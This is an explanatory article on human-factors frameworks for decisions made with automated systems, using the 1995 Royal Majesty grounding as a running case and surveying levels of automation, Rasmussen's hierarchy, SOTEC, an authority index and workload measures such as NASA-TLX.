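# Human-factors frameworks for decisions made with automated systems

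## Automation and the operator's changed job

Human-factors frameworks for automated systems are models of how a person reaches a decision when a machine does part of the work. Psychologists and engineers first developed them for aircraft, ships and process plants, and researchers now also apply them to software that ranks, predicts or recommends, including artificial intelligence. Most of the models centre on one person, with a workload and a degree of trust in the machine, surrounded by the task, the employer, the wider culture and the law. They all start from the observation that automating a job seldom removes the person from it but changes what the person has to do. A 1995 ship accident is one of the best-documented cases.

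### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 and ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island the following night, with 1,509 people aboard. No one was killed or injured, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear, but the ship was 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The fullest record is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

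About 52 minutes after departure, a cable came loose from the GPS receiver's antenna. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, and estimated the ship's position from the last known one, using compass heading and speed. It chirped for one second and showed DR and SOL on a small screen. The autopilot kept steering by the receiver's position and so no longer corrected for wind or current. Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot (17 miles in some 33 hours), while the map on the bridge console showed it on track.

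The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. The alarm could not go off in this situation because the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions were practically identical and equally wrong. Raytheon's receiver marked its data as invalid in a status field, but STN Atlas's autopilot did not read that field because its designers expected a receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blanks or stop sending. The receiver also had a switch for a louder external alarm, which the installer left unconnected.

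The officers had other ways to find the GPS error. A second receiver, Loran-C, used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two officers testified that they compared the receivers from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was cross-checking deliberately. The officers plotted the position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots would match the screen even when the GPS was wrong. Officers normally set the depth alarm to 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was set to 0. At 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

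Early that evening the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck about 17 miles further west. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights to port, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

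"Human error" is a poor description of all but the last two hours of the thirty-two, when an officer reported a buoy he had not seen, which was wrong on any account. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reviewed the voyage from the crew's point of view and asked why each action made sense at the time. The letters DR were about a sixth of the size of the position digits, on a screen of 7.5 by 9 centimetres, on a chart table behind a curtain. An officer who went there to plot a fix was looking for the digits, which looked the same as usual.

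"Machine fault" is no better an explanation. A cable failed, but the receiver, the autopilot and the comparison alarm all worked as designed. Lützhöft and Dekker reject the NTSB's label of a "single-point" failure because several things had to go wrong, and none would have been enough alone. The NTSB's formal finding is broader than that label, though. In it, the NTSB cites the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design and procedures of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Kaci and Sharma (2026), in *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, still call groundings a critical safety concern despite advances in bridge automation.

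### Basic terms

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard defines it more narrowly, as technology that carries out functions a person used to perform. The broader definition better fits a satellite receiver, which times signals from orbit, a task no navigator ever did. It also covers AI systems without a special clause.

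The operator is the person who uses, supervises or can overrule the automation while it works. Under supervisory control, the machine handles the minute-to-minute work while the operator sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act without that person's decision, "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the person takes no part. Human-factors writers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who still has a duty to supervise but is no longer actively involved in the process, as the NTSB did for the watch officers.

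Workload is the demand a task places on an operator's limited mental capacity. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following the automation, and it can differ from trust, for instance when an operator trusts a device but has no time to switch it on. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next.

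### From lists to levels and stages

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air-traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. It rated people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed, force, repetition and computation. A designer who follows Fitts's list assigns each function of a job to whichever does it better. The FAA standard still follows this rule, recommending that designers automate only what machines do well and leave to the operator any task that calls for flexibility in an unpredictable environment.

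The method's weakness is that it assumes the rest of the job stays the same after a machine takes over part of it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". On the Royal Majesty, for example, position-finding went to a device accurate to within 100 metres, as the list would advise. This created a new task, checking whether the device was still receiving satellite signals, which could not have appeared on any earlier list of a navigator's functions.

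Fitts's method also assigns each function to either a human or a machine. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced that choice with a scale of ten levels. The FAA standard's version, renumbered here from the bottom, is as follows.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
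| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out an action if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement |

Up to level 5, the system acts only with the operator's consent, so the operator is in the loop. At level 6, the operator is on the loop and has a limited time to veto an action before the system carries it out. From level 7 upward, the operator learns of the action afterwards or not at all.

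A single level of automation for a whole system is still crude, because a machine may do much of one part of a decision and none of another. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level of automation. The wording of the ten-step scale suits the last two stages, but the first two can usually be rated only as "low" or "high".

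A conflict predictor is a program that warns an air-traffic controller when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. One mentioned in the FAA standard runs an algorithm over data from primary radar (echoes off the aircraft) and secondary radar (replies from equipment on board). Acquisition is highly automated, and so is analysis, because the program works out which pairs of aircraft are at risk. At the choosing stage, a program that only warns is at level 1, while one that also proposes a turn for one of the aircraft is at level 4. Acting is at level 1 in both cases, because the controller speaks to the pilot and the pilot flies the turn. This profile of levels is useful when a warning turns out to be false, because the fault may lie in the radar data or in the algorithm, and each needs a different remedy. It also makes design rules easy to state, such as the FAA's advice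 that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, designers should stop at suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4 at the choosing stage.

### The dispute over levels

Critics complain that levels of automation describe the machine and leave out the work that person and machine do together. A single scale also implies that more automation means less human control, although a good tool can increase both. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he had expected.

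The Royal Majesty case supports the complaint to some extent. Lützhöft and Dekker list three conditions that earlier research had linked to operators being surprised by automation: the machine acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's understanding of the machine has gaps, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Only the first has much to do with the level of automation. If the main console had displayed the letters DR and an alarm had sounded until somebody silenced it, the watch officer would have had a much easier job, even though every stage of the navigation system would have kept the same level of automation.

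In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the concept of stages and levels of automation against David Kaber, who had questioned its usefulness in design. Wickens sees the concept as a way to show a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation tends to help in routine conditions and to hurt when the automation fails. He claims only that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Parasuraman's own procedure is a stronger defence, because it makes the effect on the operator the first test of a design. In *Designing automation for human use* (2000), the designer picks a type and level of automation, then assesses four effects on the operator: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking the automation too little) and loss of skill. Reliability, the risks attached to the decision and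 ease of integration come second. The model offers less guidance on displays, alarms and training, so a designer who has settled the levels still has most of the operator's job left to design.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of the job that automation leaves to the operator is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argues that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify, which tend to be the easy parts. The operator keeps the rest, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching for a rare fault is tiring, and people do it badly. Taking over requires skill, which fades without the practice that automation has removed. It also requires more skill than ordinary manual work, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concludes that the operator of a highly automated system needs more training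 than before, though people usually expect the operator to need less.

STN Atlas warned in its manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. By Bainbridge's reasoning, this would cause trouble because someone would then have to supervise the automated supervisor. The comparison alarm was already a form of automated supervision. The officers came to depend on it and stopped looking at the DR and SOL indicators it was meant to back up. The NTSB called this pattern a primary/backup inversion, a term borrowed from Wiener and Curry (1980).

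The second officer's training also fits her argument. He had three weeks of on-the-job instruction in routine conditions, and the cruise line bought none of the classroom or simulator courses that STN Atlas sold. Her point about fading skill fits less well. None of the four officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before the Royal Majesty, and the second officer had found the buoys by eye and by radar on earlier passages, so he apparently still had the skill but did not use it.

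One proposed remedy is to return control to the operator at intervals. The FAA standard cites laboratory experiments in which short periods of automation, such as ten-minute cycles of manual and automated control, did not reduce performance. Those conditions are very different from an ocean passage of a day and a half.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. Disuse is rejecting or switching off automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who refused to work with automated controllers, and frequent false alarms also commonly lead to disuse. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without proper regard for how this affects the operator's performance.

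Lee and See treat the Royal Majesty as a case of people trusting automation when they should not have, and the officers' dependence on the map display was certainly misuse. But the abuse came earlier, when others put the receiver out of sight of the console, left its external alarm unconnected and decided against the manufacturer's training, all before the second officer took his watch. The depth alarm does not quite fit any of the three terms. It was set to 0, which looks like disuse, but 0 was the normal setting in port, where the alarm would otherwise have sounded continuously, and nobody changed it when the ship put to sea.

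## How layered frameworks are built

A layered framework sets the operator and the automation inside surrounding environments and describes how each environment affects decisions. It can therefore include people who influence a decision from elsewhere. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the installer, the cruise line's managers and the equipment makers' engineers helped shape the second officer's decisions, though they were not on the bridge with him. A model of only the officer and his screen would leave them out.

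Most of these frameworks have four parts. Levels, or layers, group people and conditions by their distance from the work, with the operator on one level, the employer on another and the regulator further out. Each level contains factors, the things that can vary there, such as the size of a display's letters or the money for training. Links connect the factors to each other and to the outcomes, usually safety and performance. Many frameworks also include feedback, where an outcome leads somebody to change the rules or the training, and this affects later work. The NTSB's investigation of the grounding is part of a feedback loop because the agency investigates accidents to recommend changes.

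People use layered frameworks to explain an accident, to design a system or to find gaps in research, and each use requires different things of the links between layers. An investigator needs links that held in the accident at hand. A designer's system does not exist yet, so the links can only be plausible. A reviewer sorting papers into categories does not need links. A framework that works well for one of these purposes can therefore be nearly worthless for another.

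In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military signal. The ship's equipment had correctly shown a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal, and the official investigation attributed the mistake to human error under stress. In the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), the law professor Mitt Regan adds a software design decision to this explanation. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate at which an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the final design left it out. The crew therefore had to compare altitude readings from different times and work out the difference in their heads or by hand, during a firefight with speedboats. Adding the design decision makes it much easier to understand why they reported a descent, but it doesn't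 explain why they reported a military signal, since the missing rate had no bearing on how the signal was identified.

Regan calls such an arrangement a sociotechnical system, one in which technology, people and institutions work together towards a goal, and notes that its parts can be far apart in time. One scheme he cites has three levels of human control over an AI weapon (technical, sociotechnical and governance) and requires activity at each level before, during and after deployment. The operator's conduct at the moment of use is therefore only one of nine places to look for a failure of control.

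### Rasmussen's levels of control

The best-known layered framework comes from a 1997 paper on risk management by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Its six levels are government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, the staff, and the hazardous work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down the hierarchy, while observations, work reports and accident analyses pass up it. People at each level try to control the level below and depend on the information passed up to find out whether they are succeeding. According to Brady and Naikar (2022), in *Development of Rasmussen’s risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences*, Rasmussen extended the framework so far beyond the workplace because the parts of modern systems had become so closely coupled that local conditions could no longer explain an accident.

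Rasmussen also described how a safe system can become unsafe without anyone deciding to make it so. He pictured daily work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially if the work crosses the first, staff face an unacceptable workload if it crosses the second, and an accident becomes likely if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to keep the work away from financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do things to keep it away from overload. Both tend to move the work towards the accident boundary. This drift is hard to notice in a system with several safeguards, because skipping one usually has no visible effect while the others hold.

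On the Royal Majesty, comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver took some effort and would have revealed no problem on almost every watch, so an officer who did it less often would have seen no harm result. The drift model fits this case, perhaps too easily. To show that the officers' practice had drifted, an investigator would need to know how often they had compared the receivers on earlier voyages.

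Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung turned the hierarchy into a method by drawing maps of accidents, called AcciMaps, with a row for each level. The analyst puts every relevant decision or condition in its row and draws arrows to whatever it affected. For the Royal Majesty, the bottom rows would hold the loose cable, the curtain around the chart table and the second officer's false report of a buoy. The master's rule about hourly plots would go above them, and the cruise line's decision on training above that. Raytheon and STN Atlas are harder to place, because neither company was above the other and the problem between their products came from assumptions that nobody had compared. An analyst can put both companies in the same row, but a vertical hierarchy does little to prompt analysts to look for links within a row.

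Rasmussen wanted to prevent accidents as well as explain them. After mapping single accidents, the analyst would combine the maps into a general one for that type of accident. The analyst would then chart which people and organisations could influence such events through their normal work, and what information passed between them. A designer could use this to build information systems that showed each decision maker the dangerous side effects of their choices. Brady and Naikar report that this mostly did not happen, and that later users have mainly used the AcciMap to analyse past accidents.

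Brady and Naikar adapted the hierarchy for designing systems that do not exist yet. Their Sociotechnical Influences Space has societal, governmental, regulatory, organisational, human and technological levels, and four outcomes: safety, productivity, health and acceptability to society. They tried it on a hypothetical future workforce of people and AI systems in the Royal Australian Air Force, which had not decided to create one. Most of the factors came from published research. An initial search returned 204,636 documents, so they restricted it to review articles, examined 725 of these and kept 51. They then added more by following citations and asking colleagues. One analyst judged which of the 725 were relevant, so the selection depended heavily on that person's view of what might matter to an air force.

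Brady and Naikar use three kinds of links. An empirical link has support from experiments, field studies or history, for example the finding that workers' health suffers when they lose autonomy in their jobs. A logical link rests on argument, and a hypothetical link rests on a conjecture drawn from earlier findings. A link justifies including a factor on the map, but it does not necessarily describe how the factors will interact once people start working. An arrow in an AcciMap usually means that one factor contributed to another, whereas an arrow in their diagram means something closer to "there is a reason to consider this factor".

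### Inputs, processes and outcomes

In 2017 Kimberly Stowers and colleagues arranged the factors by sequence instead of by rank. They used an input-process-output framework, a form familiar from research on teams, in which inputs affect people's mental processes, which in turn affect the result. Hora de Carvalho (2024) summarises the framework's contents in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*. The inputs include human expertise, the machine's reliability, its level of automation and the environment. The human processes include trust, reliance and situation awareness. The outputs are performance, such as whether the operator and machine reach their goal and how efficiently, and safety, such as accident rates.

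The middle step is useful because it lets a researcher break a vague link into several specific ones. For example, it can explain how reliable receivers could cause groundings. A reliable receiver can raise an officer's trust, higher trust can reduce checking, and less checking makes it more likely that a failure will go unnoticed. A researcher can measure each step separately and find out which fails to hold. The drawback is that everything outside the operator and machine tends to go into a single category of environmental inputs, so the cruise line's training budget would be grouped with the weather.

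Hora de Carvalho objects that the framework names things to measure without saying how to measure them. It lists trust and situation awareness but gives no mathematical definition or instrument for either, and no way to quantify "adaptiveness". This is a fair criticism of a framework for assessing systems, since two teams could follow it and produce results that can't be compared. But a mathematical definition seems too much to ask, since psychologists routinely measure attitudes with questionnaires, and a framework could specify one. Hora de Carvalho's alternative is a benchmark that he calls hypothetical.

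Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory had already tried a much narrower approach for nuclear power plants. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, looked for factors that did not overlap, and among the surrounding conditions they chose ones that an experimenter could manipulate. The first version had ten:

- properties of the automation itself: its reliability, the process by which it turns inputs into responses, and its modes
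- choices about how operator and automation share the work: the level of automation, which mental task it takes over, and whether the division can change during operation
- conditions that alter the effect of the others: the interface, the task load, unanticipated conditions and training

With so few factors, the researchers could make definite claims. Higher reliability tends to improve performance while the automation works, but it also makes the operator less likely to notice when it fails, especially under a high task load. They assumed that designers would still want the most reliable automation they could get and would have to deal with the side effects in other ways, such as an interface that makes monitoring easy. They also listed seven ways the collaboration can break down, including misuse, disuse, and an operator interfering with automation that is working properly.

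The ten factors do not include trust, because it is harder to observe and an experimenter cannot set it directly. Oxstrand and colleagues recommended measuring it but left it for later research. The factors also omit employers and regulators, except for their role in training. An investigator using this version could have explained the officers' failure to notice the receiver's change of mode very well, but would have had little reason to ask who bought the equipment.

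### Five sources of risk

SOTEC takes its categories from theories of how organisations and technologies fail. The name stands for structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources of risk. Carl Macrae of Nottingham University Business School developed it by analysing 48 public reports on a single accident, the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The reports included government and corporate investigations and investigative journalism. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) defines each source of risk and gives a typical pattern of failure for it.

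| Source of risk | Where it arises | Example of a failure pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Dependencies between parts of the system, both social and technical | Failure cascade: one failure quickly leads to others, with little chance to step in |
| Organisational | How people organise and supervise the work | Invisible automation: people receive too little information about what the automation is doing |
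| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | Hazard masking: a technical feature hides a danger or makes it ambiguous |
| Epistemic | What people know and do not know about the system | Learning lag: operations run ahead of the capacity to learn from them |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Performative production: an organisation chases a narrow public measure that does not reflect safety |

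Two of these patterns describe the Royal Majesty closely. The comparison alarm stayed silent because both of its inputs were wrong in the same way, which is hazard masking. The letters DR, small and out of sight of the console, are a good example of invisible automation. But an analyst could just as easily classify those letters as hazard masking, since they were also a technical feature that left a danger hard to see. Macrae describes the five sources as interrelated, so this overlap does not contradict the framework. Because of the overlap, though, a manager would learn very little about where the risk is from counting the problems under each heading.

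Macrae then applied SOTEC to healthcare, where AI systems read scans and recommend referrals. Between 2019 and 2021 he did 40 interviews with 35 people who developed, used, managed or regulated such systems in England. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters, seven worked for technology companies and six were clinicians. He started coding the transcripts under the framework's five sources of risk, and extended the framework to include sources of resilience, the practices that counter each kind of risk. The interviews could reveal new patterns within the five categories, including some that a car crash could not. But they could hardly show that five is the right number, because he had the categories in place before he began coding.

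*Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024) provides instructions for using SOTEC, which originally had none, and applies the framework to a cloakroom run by robots. Engineers at the University of Bristol had built 20 small robots that take people's belongings from an attendant, store them and bring them back. Each robot reacts to its neighbours and surroundings, and the group's behaviour emerges from these reactions rather than from a central program. An earlier technical analysis had found that robots might gather in front of a fire exit.

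Winter and colleagues worked in three stages. First, the lead author observed a computer scientist and two swarm engineers as they developed a safety process for the robots, then defined each of the five sources for the group and used them to identify what could go wrong. Next, the team built these risks into scenarios. Finally, they used the scenarios to write requirements for regulators. They judged the scenarios by plausibility, which combines how likely an event is with how good the evidence for that judgement is. They reasoned that nobody has the data to calculate reliable probabilities for a new system in an unpredictable place.

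A search for faulty components would miss some of these difficulties. Existing robot standards tend to treat safety as a property of each robot and to require fixed, predictable behaviour, so a swarm made entirely of compliant robots could still be unsafe. Research also suggests that one person cannot monitor a large swarm, so the owner would need a team of trained supervisors. The three engineers and scientists who helped find the risks were also building the safety process, so they knew the system well but were not the most likely people to question its basic design.

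### Scoring the operator's authority

An operator can understand a situation perfectly and still not know whether he or she is allowed to act. In *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, Chirgwin (2026) argues that existing frameworks measure workload and situation awareness but not whether operators know they are allowed to act. Chirgwin has in mind places such as the remote control rooms of Australian mines, where an operator watches a fleet of driverless trucks and has to decide when to intervene. The second officer of the Royal Majesty, by contrast, had authority because he was in charge of the watch, but he was wrong about where the ship was.

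Chirgwin's Human Authority Index has three dimensions. Decision clarity is how well people understand who decides what, how the machine reached its current state, and when to override it. Cognitive sustainability is whether operators can keep up with the job's mental demands over a shift and over a career without losing their skills. Psychosocial safety covers the operator's sense of control and purpose, and whether people feel safe to report errors. For scoring, Chirgwin adds a fourth dimension, work design, which is whether anyone planned the job to give the operator authority. The four dimensions are worth 25 points each, spread over fourteen questions. The largest items, at 10 points each, are whether operators have kept up the skill to step in and whether the organisation has explicitly assigned humans the decisions that need human judgement.

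A score out of 100 appeals to managers who need to compare several sites, but adding the points allows high scores on some questions to offset a serious failure on another. The question of whether a person can meaningfully override the system is worth 8 points, so a site where nobody can do so could in principle score 92. Chirgwin allows users to change the weights, which would reduce this problem but make scores from different sites harder to compare. Requiring a minimum score on the most important questions would be a simpler solution.

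The index also has no supporting evidence yet, as Chirgwin acknowledges, and she lists testing its scores against real safety outcomes among the next steps. She illustrates the index with two invented versions of a control room for driverless trucks. In the poor version, operators oversee more than 20 trucks, face frequent false alarms and are unsure when to step in. In the better version, the screen shows why a truck has stopped and what the operator may do about it, alarms fall into 4 priority tiers instead of 11 categories, and reports of near misses have risen by a hypothetical 34 per cent.

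### Finding what nobody has studied

A framework can also be used to sort research. In *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025) reviewed research on what influences an operator's decision to deploy weapons that can find, select and attack targets by themselves. They carried out a scoping review, which surveys what a field has studied without pooling the results. They searched mainly Scopus, ProQuest and Web of Science, and screened 642 publications. None directly examined how field operators make the decision to deploy, and most dealt with the governance, design and development of the weapons.

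Shekh and colleagues then used a Socio-Technical Framework (SOTEF) to identify gaps concerning organisational culture, training, system characteristics, human factors and operational demands. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a 2024 book, uses the same abbreviation for a Socio-Technical Feedback loop. Its example is a set of guns that fire automatically inside a predefined zone, on prior orders from a human guard. The shared abbreviation is weak evidence that the two have a common origin, so they are best treated as separate.

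The result of zero out of 642 is striking but narrow, because it covers only studies that directly examine one decision about one class of weapon. Research on how operators use other automated weapons, or on how people respond to automated advice, may still be relevant, and armed forces may have done classified work that is missing from public databases. The list of gaps also depends on the headings in the grid. A reviewer who sorts papers under a heading for training will notice if it is empty, but may not notice that a subject without a heading is unstudied.

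The frameworks differ most in what their links mean and in what a user is supposed to measure.

| Framework | Layers or parts | Unit of analysis | Causal claims or checklist? | What users measure or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's hierarchy, with AcciMaps | Government, regulators, company, management, staff, work | One accident, or a group of similar ones | Causal claims about past events | Decisions, conditions and information flows, without scores |
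| Influences space of Brady and Naikar | Societal, governmental, regulatory, organisational, human, technological | A planned workforce | Mostly a checklist, with a reason for each entry | Factors that may affect safety, productivity, health and acceptability |
| Stowers and colleagues | Inputs, human processes, performance and safety | One human-machine system | A general causal sequence | Trust, reliance, situation awareness, goal completion, accident rates |
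| Oxstrand and colleagues | Automation, shared work, surrounding conditions, failure modes | Operators and automation in a nuclear plant | Causal claims, many of them open to experiment | Task performance, situation awareness, workload, trust, system performance |
| SOTEC | Structural, organisational, technological, epistemic, cultural | An autonomous system, from development to use | A checklist of causal patterns | Documents, interviews and scenarios, without scores |
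| Human Authority Index | Decision clarity, cognitive sustainability, psychosocial safety, work design | The operator's authority in one system | A checklist with points | Fourteen questions, 100 points in total |

### Can a model of everything predict anything?

A common objection to broad frameworks is that a model that includes every factor can't predict anything. An investigator who looks hard enough will find a regulator, a manager and a designer behind any accident, so an accident that fits Rasmussen's six levels is no evidence for them. The investigator could fill in an AcciMap just as easily for a voyage that ended safely. The Royal Majesty had the same curtain at its chart table, and its company had the same training policy, on trips when the cable stayed in place. A map drawn after an accident shows which conditions were present, but not which of them led to the accident.

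This is largely right about the layers, but some of the frameworks make more specific claims that could turn out to be false. Oxstrand and colleagues expect operators to miss more failures when the automation is more reliable, and an experiment could show the opposite. Rasmussen's drift model implies that people will gradually neglect safeguards that take effort and rarely find anything, unless someone insists on them. A shipping company could test this by recording how often its officers compare receivers over a year. By contrast, the claim that organisational culture influences safety is compatible with almost any result until someone specifies which part of the culture has an effect, in which direction and by how much.

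Defenders of the broad frameworks usually reply that the frameworks are meant to show people where to look. Brady and Naikar do not claim that their influences space is complete, and they say it is not meant to predict a system's future state. They argue that it makes planners consider far more than they would with the usual methods for dividing work between people and machines. They compared it with two Australian government reports on AI ethics, which drew on workshops with 104 and 91 participants, and found that the influences space gave more explicit attention to human qualities such as empathy.

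The reply works for research planning, where an empty box on the grid can be worth knowing about. It is less convincing for design, where a longer list of considerations takes longer to go through and may bury the two or three that matter. Brady and Naikar concede that nobody has yet established their tool's value for design. To do so, researchers would have to give some design teams the framework and others a conventional method, then compare the results. Two analysts might also draw different maps from the same evidence. Critics of Rasmussen's framework complain that it has no standard list of factors for analysts to choose from. Brady and Naikar count this as a strength, because a fixed list could stop designers from noticing something new, but it leaves more to the individual analyst's judgment.

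Broader frameworks are harder to test, and it is difficult to see how any one framework could be both broad and testable. Oxstrand and colleagues made their claims testable by leaving out trust, the employer and the law. A more promising approach is to use a broad framework to decide what to study and narrower models to study it.

### From the operator outward

The frameworks have enough in common to be combined into one scheme, with the operator at the centre. The task and its conditions place a workload on the operator, who trusts and relies on the automation to varying degrees. These factors determine how well the operator and automation perform together. (Psychologists also divide trust itself into three layers, but those describe where a person's trust comes from.) Around them are the organisation, which decides on equipment, staffing and training, and the wider society, whose attitudes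 affect what employers and operators regard as normal. The outermost layer is the law, which includes liability, duties of human oversight and the debate over "meaningful human control" of weapons. Accidents and near misses feed back into all the layers when they lead to new rules, different training courses or redesigned screens.

Researchers can test some claims about the inner layers by experiment. For example, they can give one group of operators a reliable machine and another group an unreliable one, then compare how often each group misses a failure. They cannot randomly assign cultures to companies or laws to countries, so claims about the outer layers depend more on surveys, case studies and accident reports.

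The outer layers also affect a decision only through the inner ones. A law on human oversight has no effect in a control room unless it changes the equipment, the number of staff, or what the operator knows and is willing to do. Similarly, a claim that the cruise line's refusal to buy training contributed to the grounding needs a link through an inner layer, for example that an officer who had taken the course would have known to look for the letters DR.

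## Operational demands and operator workload

The operational environment is the task and its conditions, such as the time available, the quality of the information and the number of machines to look after. It affects decisions largely through workload. An operator who easily handles an alarm on a quiet watch may struggle with it when three others are sounding and the radio link keeps dropping out.

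### Ships run from the shore

Running a crewless ship remotely combines most of the conditions that make an operator's work harder. In *What factors may influence decision-making*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2022) reviewed 65 papers on how people make decisions with automated systems, looking for lessons for operators who will control such ships from a centre on land or aboard another vessel.

An officer on a ship's bridge feels the ship roll, hears the engines and sees the weather. A remote operator gets the same facts as numbers and pictures on a screen, and has to interpret what an officer aboard would simply notice. Designers can make up for the lost sensations by sending more data, but this gives the operator more to read. Some uncertainty remains, because the operator cannot walk to the engine room to check a suspicious figure. If a sensor fails or the link slows, the operator has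 to work out whether the problem is in the ship or in the data, while still running the ship.

Automation also makes it tempting to give each operator several vessels. Lynch and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is already hard to monitor one vehicle with existing interfaces. A ship in open water may need no intervention for long periods, so the operator's attention drifts. When something goes wrong, the operator must first understand an unfamiliar situation, and an emergency may not leave enough time for that.

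Lynch and colleagues knew of no accident involving a crewless ship, so they examined the crash of a Watchkeeper drone at West Wales Airport in 2018. The drone touched down, but its system did not register contact with the ground, so it aborted the landing and began to climb for another attempt. Meanwhile, it had veered off the runway. The operator saw this and tried to abort manually after the automatic abort had begun. The operator then cut the engine, believing the drone had landed on the grass, though a pilot aboard would probably have felt the climb. The drone was 40 feet up and crashed shortly afterwards.

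The review is better at identifying risks than at showing how large they are. Most of its evidence comes from aviation, control rooms and military research, and drone operators usually have less time to decide than ship operators because drones move faster. Workload comes up under several of the review's seven themes, including decision support and the division of tasks, but is not a theme itself. The most specific advice on workload, from a study of control rooms, is to avoid peaks in supervisory work and keep mental demand fairly constant.

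### Limited capacity

As a task takes more mental capacity, people can maintain their performance for a while by trying harder, but beyond some point they start to miss things or slow down. Their performance can also fall when they have very little to do. A designer who wants good decisions therefore has to avoid both overload and underload.

According to Wickens's multiple-resource theory, people draw on several mental resources rather than a single pool of capacity. Two tasks interfere with each other more if both need the eyes, involve words, or call for a response at the same moment. An operator watching a radar display can therefore take in a spoken warning more easily than a written one. But the two tasks compete again once the operator has to think about what the warning means, so moving alerts from the screen to a loudspeaker only partly reduces the interference.

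Engineers can use this theory to estimate workload numerically. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) used IMPRINT, a US Army program that estimates workload from the interference between simultaneous tasks. They modelled all 192 combinations of subtasks in their flight simulation and gave each a score, so the simulator could look up the expected workload at any moment without measuring the person. This is convenient for an experiment, but the scores don't account for the person's skill or fatigue.

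### Measuring workload

The best-known measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. In the full version, the operator also goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. Here are invented answers from someone who has just spent an hour supervising three ships:

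| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 320 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which is 320 ÷ 6, or about 53. The weights matter here because the lowest rating, for physical demand, has no weight in the first score and a sixth of the weight in the second. A score of 66 is mainly useful for comparison with the same person's score on another version of the job. Neither score is a percentage of the operator's capacity.

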